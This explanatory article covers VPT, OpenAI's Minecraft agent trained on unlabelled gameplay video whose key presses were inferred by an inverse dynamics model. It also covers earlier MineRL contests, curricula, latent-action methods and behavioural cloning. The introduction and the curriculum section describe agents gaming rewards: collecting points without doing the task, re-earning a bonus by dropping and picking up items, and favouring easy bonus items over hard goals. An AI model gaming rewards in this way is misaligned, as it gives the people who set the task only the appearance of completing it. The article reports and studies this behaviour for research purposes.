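# Minecraft agents trained from unlabelled human gameplay video, and the unintended shortcuts they learn

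## Why Minecraft is hard for a learning agent

Minecraft is a video game in which the player walks around a three-dimensional world of cubic blocks, digs blocks out and builds things with them. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the game to test programs that learn, and players have posted hundreds of thousands of hours of their own play online. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a program to play mostly from such videos, even though an ordinary video does not record which keys the player pressed. After further training, the program crafted a diamond pickaxe, which nobody had reported a program doing before. Programs that learn to play can also learn unintended behaviour, such as collecting points without doing the task the points were meant to reward.

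The more obvious way to train a program, letting it play and rewarding it when it does well, makes almost no progress in Minecraft if the program has to use a person's controls. This is the main reason to guess key presses from video instead.

### The game and its technology tree

In survival mode, the mode relevant here, the player starts with nothing in a world that is randomly generated for each new game. The player has health and hunger bars and has to find food. Zombies and other enemies come out at night, and caves and lava lie underground. The game sets no single objective, so players make up their own.

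Items the player picks up go into an inventory, which is a grid of slots. Nine of these slots, called the hotbar, stay visible along the bottom of the screen. To craft an item, the player opens a menu, drags ingredients into a small crafting grid with the mouse and takes out the finished item.

Minecraft items unlock one another in an order that players call the technology tree. Hitting a tree trunk with a bare hand for about three seconds yields a log. Logs make planks, and planks make sticks and a crafting table, a block that opens a larger crafting grid once the player places it on the ground. At the table, planks and sticks make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. Stone makes a furnace and a better pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The furnace uses fuel to turn the ore into ingots, and ingots make an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Three diamonds and two sticks make a diamond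 pickaxe. Finding the diamonds is a large part of the difficulty. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019), in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, put iron at 20 times as common. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019), in *MineRL*, counted 371 items in the full hierarchy and estimated that a single player would need several hundred hours to cover them all.

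Baker and colleagues paid people to play and timed them.

| Stage | Median time, proficient player | Consecutive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 50 seconds | about 970 |
| Wooden tools | 1.2 minutes | about 1,390 |
| Stone tools | 2.3 minutes | about 2,790 |
| Diamond pickaxe | over 20 minutes | over 24,000 |

The last row gives only a lower bound on the median, because fewer than half of the players had the pickaxe when their 20 minutes ran out.

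### The controls

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, here the game. At every step it receives an observation (what the screen shows) and returns an action (some keys and a mouse movement). Its policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns what the agent sees into its next action. An episode is one run of play, from a fresh start to a cut-off. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy recorded human play. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays for itself, a reward function gives it points for certain events, and training makes the actions that led to points more likely. The agent can't learn this way if it never receives any points.

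The agent that Baker and colleagues trained has almost the same controls as a human player. It picks an action 20 times a second. It has keys for walking, jumping, sneaking and sprinting, a left mouse button for attacking, a right one for using or placing things, number keys for the nine hotbar slots, and keys to open the inventory and drop the held item. The only control it lacks is free typing, which a human could use to search the recipe book. Its only input is the game's picture, shrunk from 640 by 360 pixels to 128 by 128, the smallest size at which the researchers found the menus still legible. It gets no list of what it is carrying and has to read that from the screen.

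The agent moves the mouse relative to its current position, choosing one of 11 amounts on each axis, with finer steps for small movements. These movements turn the character's head, or move a cursor when a menu is open. The agent has no single action for crafting a pickaxe, so it has to open the menu, move the cursor to the planks, pick them up, carry them to the right squares, do the same with the sticks, and collect the result, all in steps of a twentieth of a second.

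Twenty on-off buttons and two mouse axes allow about 120 million combinations at each step. Many are pointless, such as pressing forward and back together, which leaves the character standing still. Baker and colleagues still counted roughly 520,000 after removing these.

### One log

Suppose the agent already stands in front of a tree and looks straight at it. To get one log it must hold the attack button for three seconds, which means choosing "attack" 60 times in a row. Letting go resets the damage to the block. An agent that flips a fair coin at each step over whether to press the button therefore succeeds with probability

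(1/2)^60 ≈ 8.7 × 10^-19,

or about 10^-18. If it kept flipping 20 times a second, it would wait between three and four billion years on average for its first unbroken run of 60.

Baker and colleagues give this example for a "naive random policy", and it assumes a 50% chance of pressing attack at each step. A policy that pressed attack 90% of the time would hold it for 60 steps in a row about once in 550 tries. But nothing in particular makes a newly initialized network favour attack, and it receives the reward that would reinforce attacking only after it gets a log. An agent that attacked that often would also be bad at walking to the next tree or using menus. In the experiments, an agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably.

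### Sparse rewards, and goals that depend on one another

A log is the first of about a dozen items on the way to a diamond. If the agent gets points only for the diamond, the reward is sparse: it arrives after thousands of actions or, far more likely, never. The goal is also hierarchical, since each item requires the ones before it. The chance of completing the chain by luck is the product of the chances of the separate steps,

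P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance of a step given that the agent has managed the previous ones. Even at a generous one in ten per step, twelve steps come to one in a trillion. And the later chances cannot improve for a long time, because an agent that has never held an iron ingot has had no practice in doing anything with one. Guss and colleagues called it "practically impossible" to get a diamond by naive random exploration. (Dreamer, a later agent that practises inside a learned simulator of the game, did reach diamonds without human examples.)

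The agent can also lose what it has gained. It can die by drowning, falling off a cliff, walking into lava or meeting a zombie. In the set-up of Baker and colleagues, death does not end the episode, but the character drops everything it was carrying and reappears near where it started. The agent can also lose items by pressing the drop key, which an agent that chooses keys at random presses about as often as any other. Some of these dangers are hard to learn to avoid, even after repeated failure. Drowning takes a while, so the character dies many steps after the decision to enter the water, and training has trouble connecting the two. Guss and colleagues suspected that such long gaps between cause and effect account for much of the difficulty.

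Rewarding intermediate steps helps, but the agent still completes some of them too rarely, a problem described in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022). To make a wooden pickaxe, for example, the agent must make a crafting table, place it, face it and then choose to craft. It needs to do this only once per episode, so it hardly learns from the event even when the reward follows immediately. It gets much more practice at chopping wood.

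### How earlier work made the game easier

Before 2022, researchers mostly dealt with these difficulties by changing the controls. Much of their work built on the MineRL project, for which Guss and colleagues ran a public Minecraft server and recorded players who gave permission. They released over 500 hours of play with every key press included, which amounts to more than 60 million pairs of game state and action. They also tried some standard learning methods on the easiest tasks. In one of these tasks, the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe, chooses among ten actions, and has to collect 64 units of wood.

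Human players collected all 64 logs. Two standard reinforcement learning methods averaged 3.7 and 2.6 logs over their best hundred episodes, after about 12 million frames of practice each. An agent acting at random averaged 3.8. Random play gets some wood here because the agent has an axe and a short list of actions, which makes the task much easier than one that takes 60 presses with a bare hand. A policy that imitated the recorded players averaged 43.9 logs, though its results varied widely between episodes. On this task at least, human examples helped far more than practice.

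The dataset became the basis of a yearly contest to get a diamond within 15 minutes, or 18,000 steps. Agents earned points once per episode for each item on the way, from 1 for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond. Everything up to the stone pickaxe is worth 99 points, and the full chain 1,571. Agents crafted each item with a single command and didn't have to use a menu. The organisers wanted methods that learn from little experience, so they allowed only eight million steps of training, about 110 hours of play.

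No agent obtained a diamond in the MineRL competition in 2019, its first year, or in 2020. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the winning agent got as far as "the penultimate prerequisite item", and that all nine top teams had cut the list of actions down further, for instance by deleting actions that expert players almost never used. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers tried to stop this kind of tailoring in 2020. They scrambled the inventory data and the actions into vectors of 64 numbers with no readable meaning, so that a team could no longer write a rule such as "if you have three logs, make planks".

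For 2021 the organisers kept the strict track and added a second one that permitted almost anything. Kanervisto and colleagues report that the strict track's winner averaged 76.97 points, less than the total for collecting every item up to the stone pickaxe. The open track's winner scored 645.55 and found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes, the first in any of the contests. That team had designed 20 useful actions by hand, blocked some of them when they made no sense, written a more detailed reward function, and trained on 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the strict track's allowance. The runner-up programmed nearly everything as fixed rules, used learning only for chopping trees, and still got a diamond in 10% of runs.

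One comparison in the VPT paper is a little misleading. Baker and colleagues write that others had obtained diamonds with about 0.1% reliability in 15 minutes, always with a simplified action space. The 0.1% figure is far too low, since earlier work had reached 21% under the same time limit. The point about simplified actions is correct and more important. Kanervisto and colleagues note that with the contest's simplified controls, a single if-then statement can handle crafting, whereas finding and reaching a tree is hard to program. Crafting is also hard when the agent has to use a mouse and a menu.

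Another approach kept the goal the same but used a curriculum, which trains an agent on easy tasks before hard ones. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), an agent had to find a target in small Minecraft rooms separated by walls and lava. The agent made no progress when trained only on the four-room version, but learned to handle it acceptably when it started with one room and worked up through five stages.

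OpenAI later tried this at scale in the full game, in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021). The researchers named one of 107 items, gave the agent five minutes to fetch it, and then named another. They counted an item as learned if the agent succeeded in more than 5% of attempts. When they chose items uniformly at random and rewarded the agent only for fetching the named one, it learned 17, all of which it could get without mining.

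The researchers first added a bonus for collecting any item that was new in that episode, whatever the agent had been told to fetch, which raised the count to 43. They had to design the bonus so that the agent could not earn it repeatedly by dropping an item and picking it up again. But when given a hard goal, the agent could still do better by collecting easy items for their bonuses. The researchers therefore removed the bonus for each item once the agent could fetch it more than 10% of the time, and the count rose to about 70.

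The last step was the curriculum itself. For each item, the software kept two running averages of the agent's success rate, one quick to react and one slow. A gap between them means that the agent is getting better or worse at that item, and training concentrated on the items with the largest gaps. That brought the total to 82, including a few of the diamond items. Counting declines was important, because a version that looked only for improvement reached 79 but kept losing its underground skills while it practised on the surface. These are single runs, since each took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, and the researchers released the study as "partial work".

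The controls in that study also made the task much easier. The agent could craft, equip and place items by direct command. Most of its actions repeated for four frames, which cuts the presses needed for a log from 60 to 15 and improves the odds of getting one by coin flips from one in 10^18 to about one in 33,000. A special "channel attack" action continued the attack for as long as the tool in hand required, so the agent could break a block with a single choice.

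## Recovering the missing key presses from video

Minecraft players had already put more footage online than anyone could afford to commission, but it lacked the key presses that a program needs to copy the players. Baker and colleagues paid a small group of people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse along with the picture. They used this contractor data to train an inverse dynamics model (IDM), a network that infers each action from how the screen changes in the frames around it. They then ran the IDM over the online footage. Each action it predicts is a pseudo-label, which later training treats as if someone had recorded it.

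### Finding usable video

The researchers wanted videos of single-player survival mode on a computer, preferably in version 1.16 and with the game's default look. They ran about 30 searches, such as "minecraft survival for beginners", a few of them in other languages. They rejected videos whose titles or descriptions, where available, contained terms like "xbox 360", "multiplayer", "timelapse" or "how to install". That left about 270,000 hours of video.

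Much of this video was still unsuitable because it showed the player's face in a corner, had a channel logo over the game, or wasn't in survival mode. To find the usable stretches, the researchers had five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, sort 8,800 still frames at one cent each. The workers could recognise survival mode by the rows of hearts and drumsticks near the bottom of the screen. A quarter of the frames showed clean survival play, a quarter showed survival play with something laid over it, and half showed no survival play.

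These judgements were used to train an automatic classifier. CLIP, an existing image network, first converts each frame into a list of 1,024 numbers. A support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier that learns a boundary between groups of points, then uses those numbers to classify the frame as clean or not.

Baker and colleagues applied the classifier to three frames per second of video and dropped any video with fewer than 80% clean frames. In the rest, they replaced each frame's label with the majority label of the seven frames around it, so that one odd frame would not split a clean stretch in two. They then kept every clean stretch that lasted at least five seconds. About 70,000 hours remained, roughly a quarter of the original video. They thought a large enough model would probably have handled the unclean video too, and filtered mainly for simplicity and to save computing time.

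### How the model infers an action

Write o₁, o₂, … for the frames of a clip, a_t for the action at step t, and T for the last frame. A policy that plays the game has to choose its action from the frames so far:

π(a_t | o₁, …, o_t)

The bar means "given". The inverse dynamics model estimates the same action from the whole clip:

p_IDM(a_t | o₁, …, o_T)

Training minimises −log p_IDM(a_t | o₁, …, o_T), summed over the recorded actions. Each term is large when the network assigned a low probability to the action the player took.

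The two formulas differ only in where the frames stop, but this changes the problem a lot. Someone standing in front of a tree might chop it, walk around it or stop to talk to the audience, so a model that has only the past frames must guess what the player intends. A model that also has the next second of video can use what happened on screen. It only has to learn how the game responds to keys, which is the same for every player.

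Take a player who is hitting a tree trunk with a bare hand. Was the attack key down at frame t? At that moment the log is still there, and two frames later it is gone. From the past alone, suppose the chance that the player was still holding the key is 80%, since people sometimes let go. Now add the future. Since letting go resets the damage, the log would hardly ever vanish at t+2 if the player had released the key at t. Say that it vanishes at that moment with probability 0.9 if the key was down and 0.01 if it was not. Then

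P(key down | log vanishes) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.997.

These numbers are invented, and the network doesn't explicitly do this calculation, but it can learn the same connection from examples. The log's disappearance also shows that the player held the key through nearly all of the swing.

The network takes in 128 frames at a time, which is 6.4 seconds of play. Its first layer is a temporal convolution, which blends each frame with the two before it and the two after it, so the network's information about frame t already includes the disappearance at t+2. Baker and colleagues trained the model with and without this layer and found it "extremely important". An image-processing network then handles each frame separately. Four attention layers follow, and they let each frame use information from every other frame in the clip, so the end of a three-second swing can affect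 the label at its beginning. The network outputs a separate yes-or-no prediction for each key and one of 11 amounts for each axis of mouse movement.

The model has no later frames to help it label the last frame of a clip. If a clip ended while a log was still standing, for example, the model would have to guess what the player intended. The researchers therefore moved the 128-frame window along the video 64 frames at a time and kept only the middle 64 predictions from each position. Frame 100 of one window, for instance, is labelled when it becomes frame 36 of the next. Every label is therefore based on at least about 1.6 seconds of video on each side, except at the very start and end of a video.

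### How good the labels are

The final model trained on 1,962 hours of contractor data, made up of general play and some sessions of collecting wood. The researchers randomly altered the colours of each clip a little, and rotated, stretched and shifted it slightly. This presumably helped the model handle online videos that look a little different from the contractors' recordings.

On contractor recordings it had not been trained on, the model predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly. Its predictions also accounted for 97% of the variation in the players' mouse movements (an R² of 0.97).

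Both figures come from recordings like those the model trained on, made with the same software and fixed graphics settings. The pseudo-labels for the online videos are probably wrong more often, but nobody can measure this directly because the true key presses are unknown.

A single accuracy figure for all keys can also overstate a model's performance, because an average can hide failures on rare actions. Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) make this point about inverse dynamics models for games in general in *Pixels to Keys*. They trained such models on the racing game Trackmania and scored each key separately. Minecraft players seldom press the inventory key, for example, so a model that never predicted it would still be right about that key at nearly every step, but a policy trained on such labels would never learn to open the inventory and craft.

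A better test of the labels is what a policy can learn from them. Baker and colleagues trained several inverse dynamics models on different amounts of contractor data and used each to label the same online video, about 3,000 hours of players starting out in new worlds. They then trained a fresh policy on each set of labels and let it play. The policy crafted nothing when the labelling model had been trained on less than 10 hours of contractor data, and it made crafting tables only when that model had 50 hours or more. Crafting increased quickly up to 100 hours of contractor data, and little or not at all beyond that.

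This is decent evidence that the labels were good enough for the early game, since crafting with a mouse and a menu takes a long sequence of correct actions. It is weaker evidence about the later game, because the test never reached furnaces or iron, which involve actions that would appear less often in 100 hours of recordings. Each point is also a single training run.

The researchers also checked their main assumption, that inferring actions is easier than predicting them. They trained a policy by behavioural cloning, meaning that it learned to predict the player's action from past frames only, and gave it the same contractor data as the inverse dynamics model. The policy needed about a hundred times as much data to do equally well. So a fixed budget of recorded play goes much further if it trains a labeller for other people's videos than if it trains the player directly. (The policy cloned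 from the labelled videos did learn to gather wood and occasionally make a crafting table.)

### What the labels cost

Baker and colleagues conclude that about $2,000 of contractor data was enough to make the online video usable. They hired players through the freelancing site UpWork at $20 an hour, so $2,000 buys 100 hours of play, the point where the gains levelled off in the experiment above. But the model they used to label their 70,000 hours of video was trained on nearly 2,000 hours of contractor data.

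| Contractor data | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 100 hours, which they estimate would suffice | $2,000 |
| About 2,000 hours, which they used for the labelling model | $40,000 |
| About 4,500 hours, behind all the published results | $90,000 |
| All contractor pay, including recordings they never used | $160,000 |

The estimate is plausible for the cloned policy, but it is a guess for the diamond pickaxe agent, because nobody trained that agent on cheaper labels. Even at $40,000, the method cost far less than recording 70,000 hours of play at $20 an hour, which would have cost $1.4 million. These figures exclude computing, and training the labelling model alone took four days on 32 graphics processors.

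### Where labelling breaks down

An inverse dynamics model can recover only key presses that have a visible effect on the screen. Pressing forward and back together, for instance, looks the same as pressing neither, and pressing jump in mid-air looks the same as not pressing it. The resulting labelling errors probably do little harm, because a wrong label with the same visible effect as the right one will usually work equally well when the policy copies it.

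Edited video is more of a problem. The filter classifies still frames one at a time, so it can't detect a cut between two clean frames. At a cut the view jumps suddenly, and the closest match in the contractor data is a violent jerk of the mouse. In sped-up footage the character moves too far between frames, and the filter for this excluded videos with "timelapse" in the title or description. These edits should spoil only the labels near the cut or in the sped-up section, but nobody has measured how many labels are affected.

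The model is also limited to Minecraft, and mostly to one version of it. The contractors all played the same build, but the video searches only favoured version 1.16, so some videos may show menus with a different layout, which makes mouse movements harder to interpret. The researchers would have to hire players again for a different game. *D2E* (2025) criticises VPT for this restriction and describes a "Generalist-IDM", trained on recordings from many kinds of desktop software and games, which can infer actions in games it wasn't trained on. If that holds up widely, researchers would no longer have to pay to record players for each new game.

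### Letting the agent record itself

Instead of paying people for labelled examples, researchers can have an agent press keys at random, record its actions and their results, and train an inverse dynamics model on the recordings. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) did this on four small simulated control tasks in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*. Their model infers an action from the states just before and after it. They used it to fill in an expert's missing actions, then cloned the expert's behaviour.

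The random practice took 1,000 steps for balancing a pole on a cart and 500,000 for a four-legged walker. The method matched the expert on the pole and came close to a leading imitation method on the walker, even though that method was given the expert's true actions. It did worse than competing methods on one task, driving an underpowered car up a hill. The two methods that practised after seeing the expert needed at least 40 times as many steps in the environment to reach the same performance.

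Random practice works here because it covers most of what the expert does. In Minecraft, random key presses hardly ever produce even a log, so the inverse dynamics model would have no examples of smelting to learn from. Torabi and colleagues also describe a version in which the cloned policy goes back and collects more data, which helped in their tasks. Baker and colleagues object that the labels still depend on the agent's own ability, because the agent must perform something like a badly labelled sequence before it can label that sequence better. Data from human players avoids this problem, since they reach furnaces without the agent's help.

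### Learning actions without any labels

A more radical idea is to let the network invent its own names for actions. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, call their version LAPO, for latent action policies. They train two networks together. An inverse dynamics model receives the frames before and after a step and produces a short code, z_t, called a latent action. A forward model receives only the earlier frames and the code, and must predict the next frame:

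z_t = IDM(o_{t−1}, o_t, o_{t+1})

ô_{t+1} = forward model(o_{t−1}, o_t, z_t)

Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted frame ô_{t+1} and the real one. The first network could make this difference small by copying the whole next frame into the code, so Schmidt and Jiang limit how much the code can hold. The best use of the limited space is to record what the earlier frames don't show, and in a simple game that is mostly what the player did.

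They then clone a policy that predicts these codes. The policy can't play until it can translate codes into key presses, but a small set of labelled steps is enough to learn the translation. In tests on 16 simple games, with video from a trained agent instead of people, fewer than 256 labelled steps gave a policy as good as one that had practised from scratch for four million steps. When the pretrained policy also practised for reward, it matched the agent in the videos within four million steps, while practice from scratch reached 44% of that agent's level.

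*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) applied the same principle to real internet video, using 30,000 hours of two-dimensional platform games and only eight latent actions. Its main aim was a playable simulator, but it also used the latent actions to label expert videos of CoinRun, a game almost certainly absent from the training data, and cloned a policy from the labelled videos. With 200 labelled expert samples to translate the latent actions into game actions, the policy solved as many levels as one cloned from the expert's true actions.

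These savings are large, but eight codes are far fewer than the half a million sensible key and mouse combinations in Minecraft. The idea also assumes that the player causes most of the unpredictable changes on the screen. A zombie that walks into view or a landscape that appears as the player turns is also missing from the earlier frames, so it can take up space in the code needed for the player's action. Schmidt and Jiang found that the codes were less tidy in games where the screen shows only part of the level. They also point out that if an action has a delayed effect, the code appears when the effect does, which is too late. A model trained on recorded keys can learn the delay.

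*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) tested LAPO on video in which other things on the screen move in step with the actions. LAPO performed poorly, and a modified version doubled its performance but did not close the gap. Adding true labels for just 2.5% of the data while the codes were being learned helped significantly. *LAFP* (2026) reports the same pattern across several studies in which about 10% of the data had labels. However, *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) proves that a modified LAPO objective recovers suitable codes from video alone under certain conditions, which messy video may not meet.

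By comparison, the contractor data for VPT came to just under 3% of the hours it was used to label, and the suggested 100 hours would be about 0.14%. In practice, then, both approaches seem to end up using a small amount of recorded play, and they differ mainly in when they use it. (Dreamer 4, an agent that practises in a learned simulator, also needs action labels for only a small part of its video.)

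### Reading the controller off the screen

Some players display their inputs while they play, usually as a picture of a gamepad in the corner with the pressed buttons lit up. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of such video from over 1,000 games. Their software finds the gamepad by comparing the video image with about 300 templates, and a network then reads the buttons and joystick positions. They made the network's training data by pasting artificial gamepads onto game footage, which gave them eight million labelled frames without having to pay anyone to play.

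The readings were checked against recordings of six games that included the true inputs. The network read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames and reached an R² of 0.84 for the joysticks. These figures aren't directly comparable with VPT's, because the games and controls differ and reading a lit-up button is a different task from inferring a key press.

The method detects presses that have no visible effect in the game, but it has errors of its own. The display lags slightly behind the player. Players also change their settings, so the same button can do different things in different videos and the same joystick push can turn the view by different amounts. An inverse dynamics model largely avoids this problem because it infers the action from what happened in the game.

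Magne and colleagues kept only stretches in which the player acted in at least half of the steps, because a policy trained on everything too often did nothing. This left 40,000 hours. They also covered up the on-screen gamepad before training the policy. Otherwise, the policy could have learned to copy actions from the gamepad in the corner of the screen and would have failed when it wasn't shown.

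The biggest limitation for Minecraft is the choice of games. The videos are skewed towards action games played with a gamepad, and few show games that need a keyboard or complicated manipulation, such as dragging planks into a crafting grid in Minecraft.

### Beyond games

Researchers have since applied the labelling step to other kinds of video. *Watch and Learn* (2025) infers clicks, scrolling and typed text from pairs of consecutive screenshots, and *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) finds such events in recordings of people using computers. Screen recordings are in some ways easier to label than Minecraft video, since typed letters usually appear on the screen.

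In robotics, *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) turns videos of people into synthetic videos of a robot, then uses an inverse dynamics model to infer the robot's joint movements. The model's finger movements were good enough, but its wrist positions were less accurate than those from a separate reconstruction of the human hand, so the method keeps the finger movements and corrects the wrist geometrically.

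## Imitating the labelled video

Once every frame had a pseudo-label, Baker and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train a policy to copy the players in the online videos. They intended this policy, the VPT foundation model, as a base for further training. On its own, it crafts far less often than a person does.

### Predicting the player's next action

For a clip of T frames, training minimises

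Σ −log π_θ(a_t | o₁, …, o_t), summed over t = 1, …, T,

with a_t ~ p_IDM(a_t | o₁, …, o_T).

Here π_θ is the policy and θ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The labels a_t come from the inverse dynamics model, which uses the whole clip, while the policy gets only the frames up to step t. As with the inverse dynamics model, the penalty grows as the probability of the labelled action falls. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The loss is the total penalty.

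A policy gets the lowest loss by matching how often players take each action in a given situation, not by choosing the best action. If 70% of players in front of a tree chop it and 30% walk past, a policy that imitates them perfectly chops it 70% of the time. At every step of the game, the agent picks an action at random according to the policy's probabilities.

Cloning avoids the exploration problem, because the agent doesn't have to discover by luck that hitting a tree yields a log. But *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) explains that recordings often cover only a small part of the situations that can arise in a game, and that small errors can add up until the agent is in situations far from any that were recorded. An agent that makes a mistake at one step in a thousand has only a 38% chance of getting through the 970 actions needed to make a crafting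 table without a mistake. Many mistakes in Minecraft are harmless, since the agent can turn back to a tree it has missed, but dropping the logs is more serious.

One remedy is to record people correcting the agent. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on more than 8,300 hours of recorded play from several dozen 3D games. They had people watch it play and take over the controls when it got stuck, then added these corrections to the training data. Baker and colleagues relied on the size and variety of their video instead.

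### The network

The foundation model has half a billion weights and nearly the same design as the inverse dynamics model. To keep it from using future frames, the researchers left out the inverse dynamics model's first layer, which blended each frame with the frames just before and after it. They also restricted the attention layers so each frame can draw only on itself and earlier frames.

The attention layers also serve as the agent's memory. For each frame, a layer stores a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content. The layer then compares a query from the current frame with the stored keys to calculate how much of each value to use. According to *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), which uses one of the released VPT models, the memory holds the keys and values of the past 128 steps, or 6.4 seconds of play.

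Training ran for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and took about nine days on 720 graphics processors, or roughly 155,000 processor-hours. That is about 50 times as many as were used to train the inverse dynamics model, though on a different type of processor.

### Encoding the keys and the mouse

Baker and colleagues first had the policy decide about each key separately, as the inverse dynamics model does. This works for labelling because the later frames usually show what the player did. It causes problems for a policy, which more often faces situations where players do quite different things.

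The researchers give an example in which half of the players press forward and attack, while the other half press left and drop. Each of the four keys is down half of the time, so a policy that chooses each key independently can do no better than press each one with probability 1/2. All 16 combinations are then equally likely, although the players used only two of them. The agent therefore picks one of the players' two combinations only one time in eight. One time in sixteen it presses nothing, which none of the players did.

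The policy can avoid this by treating each combination of keys as a single option. But giving each of the 120 million combinations of keys and mouse movements its own output would require about 5 × 10¹¹ weights in the last layer alone, a thousand times as many as the whole model has. Baker and colleagues reduced the number of combinations by grouping keys that cancel or exclude one another.

| Choice | Options |
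|---|---|
| Forward, back or neither | 3 |
| Left, right or neither | 3 |
| Sprint, sneak or neither | 3 |
| One of nine hotbar slots, or none | 10 |
| Use, drop, attack and jump, each on or off | 2⁴ = 16 |
| Move the mouse or not | 2 |

The inventory key excludes everything else, so it adds just one option:

3³ × 10 × 2⁴ × 2 + 1 = 8,641.

(Baker and colleagues give 8,461, apparently swapping two digits by mistake.) If the chosen option includes moving the mouse, a separate output picks one of 11 × 11 = 121 movements.

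This encoding coordinates the keys with one another and with whether the mouse moves, but not with where it moves. If players circle an enemy either by stepping left while turning right or by stepping right while turning left, the policy can still mix the two and step left while turning left.

In test games, policies with the two encodings collected and crafted similar amounts, but the policy that chose each key independently did nothing far more often, even though the researchers had removed every idle frame from its training data. As in the four-key example, independent choices sometimes leave all the keys up.

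Yue and colleagues needed a larger set of keys for their many games, so they had the policy choose the parts of an action one after another, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. In the four-key example, such a policy would press forward half of the time and always add attack when it did. This can represent any mixture of combinations, including links between keys and mouse direction. Running the main network for every part would be slow, so a small extra network makes the choices, which is about five times faster. Baker and colleagues had suggested this kind of encoding as future work.

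### The agent that stood still

Human players press nothing and don't move the mouse in 35% of frames, perhaps because they are waiting for a furnace, thinking or away from the computer. An early model trained to imitate them did nothing much more often, sometimes in more than 95% of frames. Baker and colleagues therefore removed idle frames from the training data.

The researchers compared four versions of the training data: one with all idle frames kept, one with all of them removed, one with only runs of three or more removed, and one with only runs of 21 or more (about a second) removed. Filtering generally increased crafting. Removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other filters, presumably because it keeps the very short pauses in normal play. The researchers found this only after training their largest models on data with no idle frames, and retraining them would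 have been too expensive.

Baker and colleagues don't explain why the clone was idle so much more than the people it copied. One possible explanation is the "copycat" problem, which *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) describes. Human actions change slowly from frame to frame, so a policy can often predict the next action correctly by repeating the last one. It can infer past actions from past frames, so it doesn't need a record of them. A policy that sees past frames can therefore achieve a lower loss than one that sees only the current frame, even on new recordings, and still play badly.

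In Minecraft, a picture that hasn't changed for a few seconds suggests that the player was idle and will probably stay idle. A human player eventually comes back and resumes playing, but the agent sees nothing that would end the pause. This explanation fits what happened, though Baker and colleagues did not test it.

If copying is the cause, larger models and more data may help. Yue and colleagues illustrate this with a toy driving problem. The driver always brakes for an obstacle, and a brake light shows whether the driver was braking a moment ago. Because obstacles stay in view for several steps, the light predicts braking quite well, but a policy that relies on it won't brake when a new obstacle appears. Deeper networks learned more quickly to respond to the obstacle and ignore the light.

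Yue and colleagues tested how much their game-playing policies, which receive past actions as well as frames, depend on the frames. They replaced about half of the frames in a clip with frames from other scenes in the same game and measured how much the predicted actions changed. The predictions of a policy that only repeats past actions would barely change. Larger models' predictions generally changed more, as did those of models trained on more data, except when the dataset was very small. This shows that these models depended more on the frames, but not that they used the right parts of them.

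### What the foundation model could do

Baker and colleagues ran the finished foundation model through 2,500 one-hour games. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, or about one every five hours, while the contractors made 5.44 per hour. The model sometimes went on to make sticks, but it made no wooden tools.

The model also picked up many habits from the videos that nobody had singled out, and it received no reward for any of them. It hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, killed zombies, made dye from flowers and took items from village chests. It could swim, cross uneven ground and pillar jump, which means climbing straight up by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underneath. People could not ask it for a particular behaviour, a limitation that the researchers began to address by adding the players' spoken commentary.

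### Cloning narrower recordings

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller, more specific dataset. Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the foundation model on two sets of recordings, hoping to improve the first few minutes of play.

For the early-game set, the researchers searched the titles and descriptions of the labelled videos for phrases such as "episode 1" and "new world", and kept the first five minutes of each matching video. They had also used these 3,000 hours to test the labels. For the house-building set, they paid contractors about $8,000 for 420 hours of play in which each player started in a new world and had ten minutes to build a simple house. Many contractors spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools. These recordings included the players' actual key presses.

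The table gives each result as a multiple of the foundation model's.

| | Early-game videos | House-building recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 | 7 |
| Planks | 6.1 | 59 |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 | 213 |
| All crafting | 5.5 | 59 |
| New skills | none | wooden tools, mining stone, stone tools |

The early-game videos were already in the foundation model's training data, which would explain why they only led the model to use its existing skills more often. The house-building recordings were new to the model, more uniform, accurately labelled and from nearly the same version of the game as the tests. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

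The figure of 213 overstates the agent's progress. Multiplied by 0.19, it comes to about 40 crafting tables an hour, seven times as many as the contractors made. No player needs that many, so the agent must have been making new tables repeatedly, perhaps because it had lost sight of the old ones. The stone tools are better evidence, because to make them the agent has to place a table, use it to make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone and then use a table again.

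### How much video it takes

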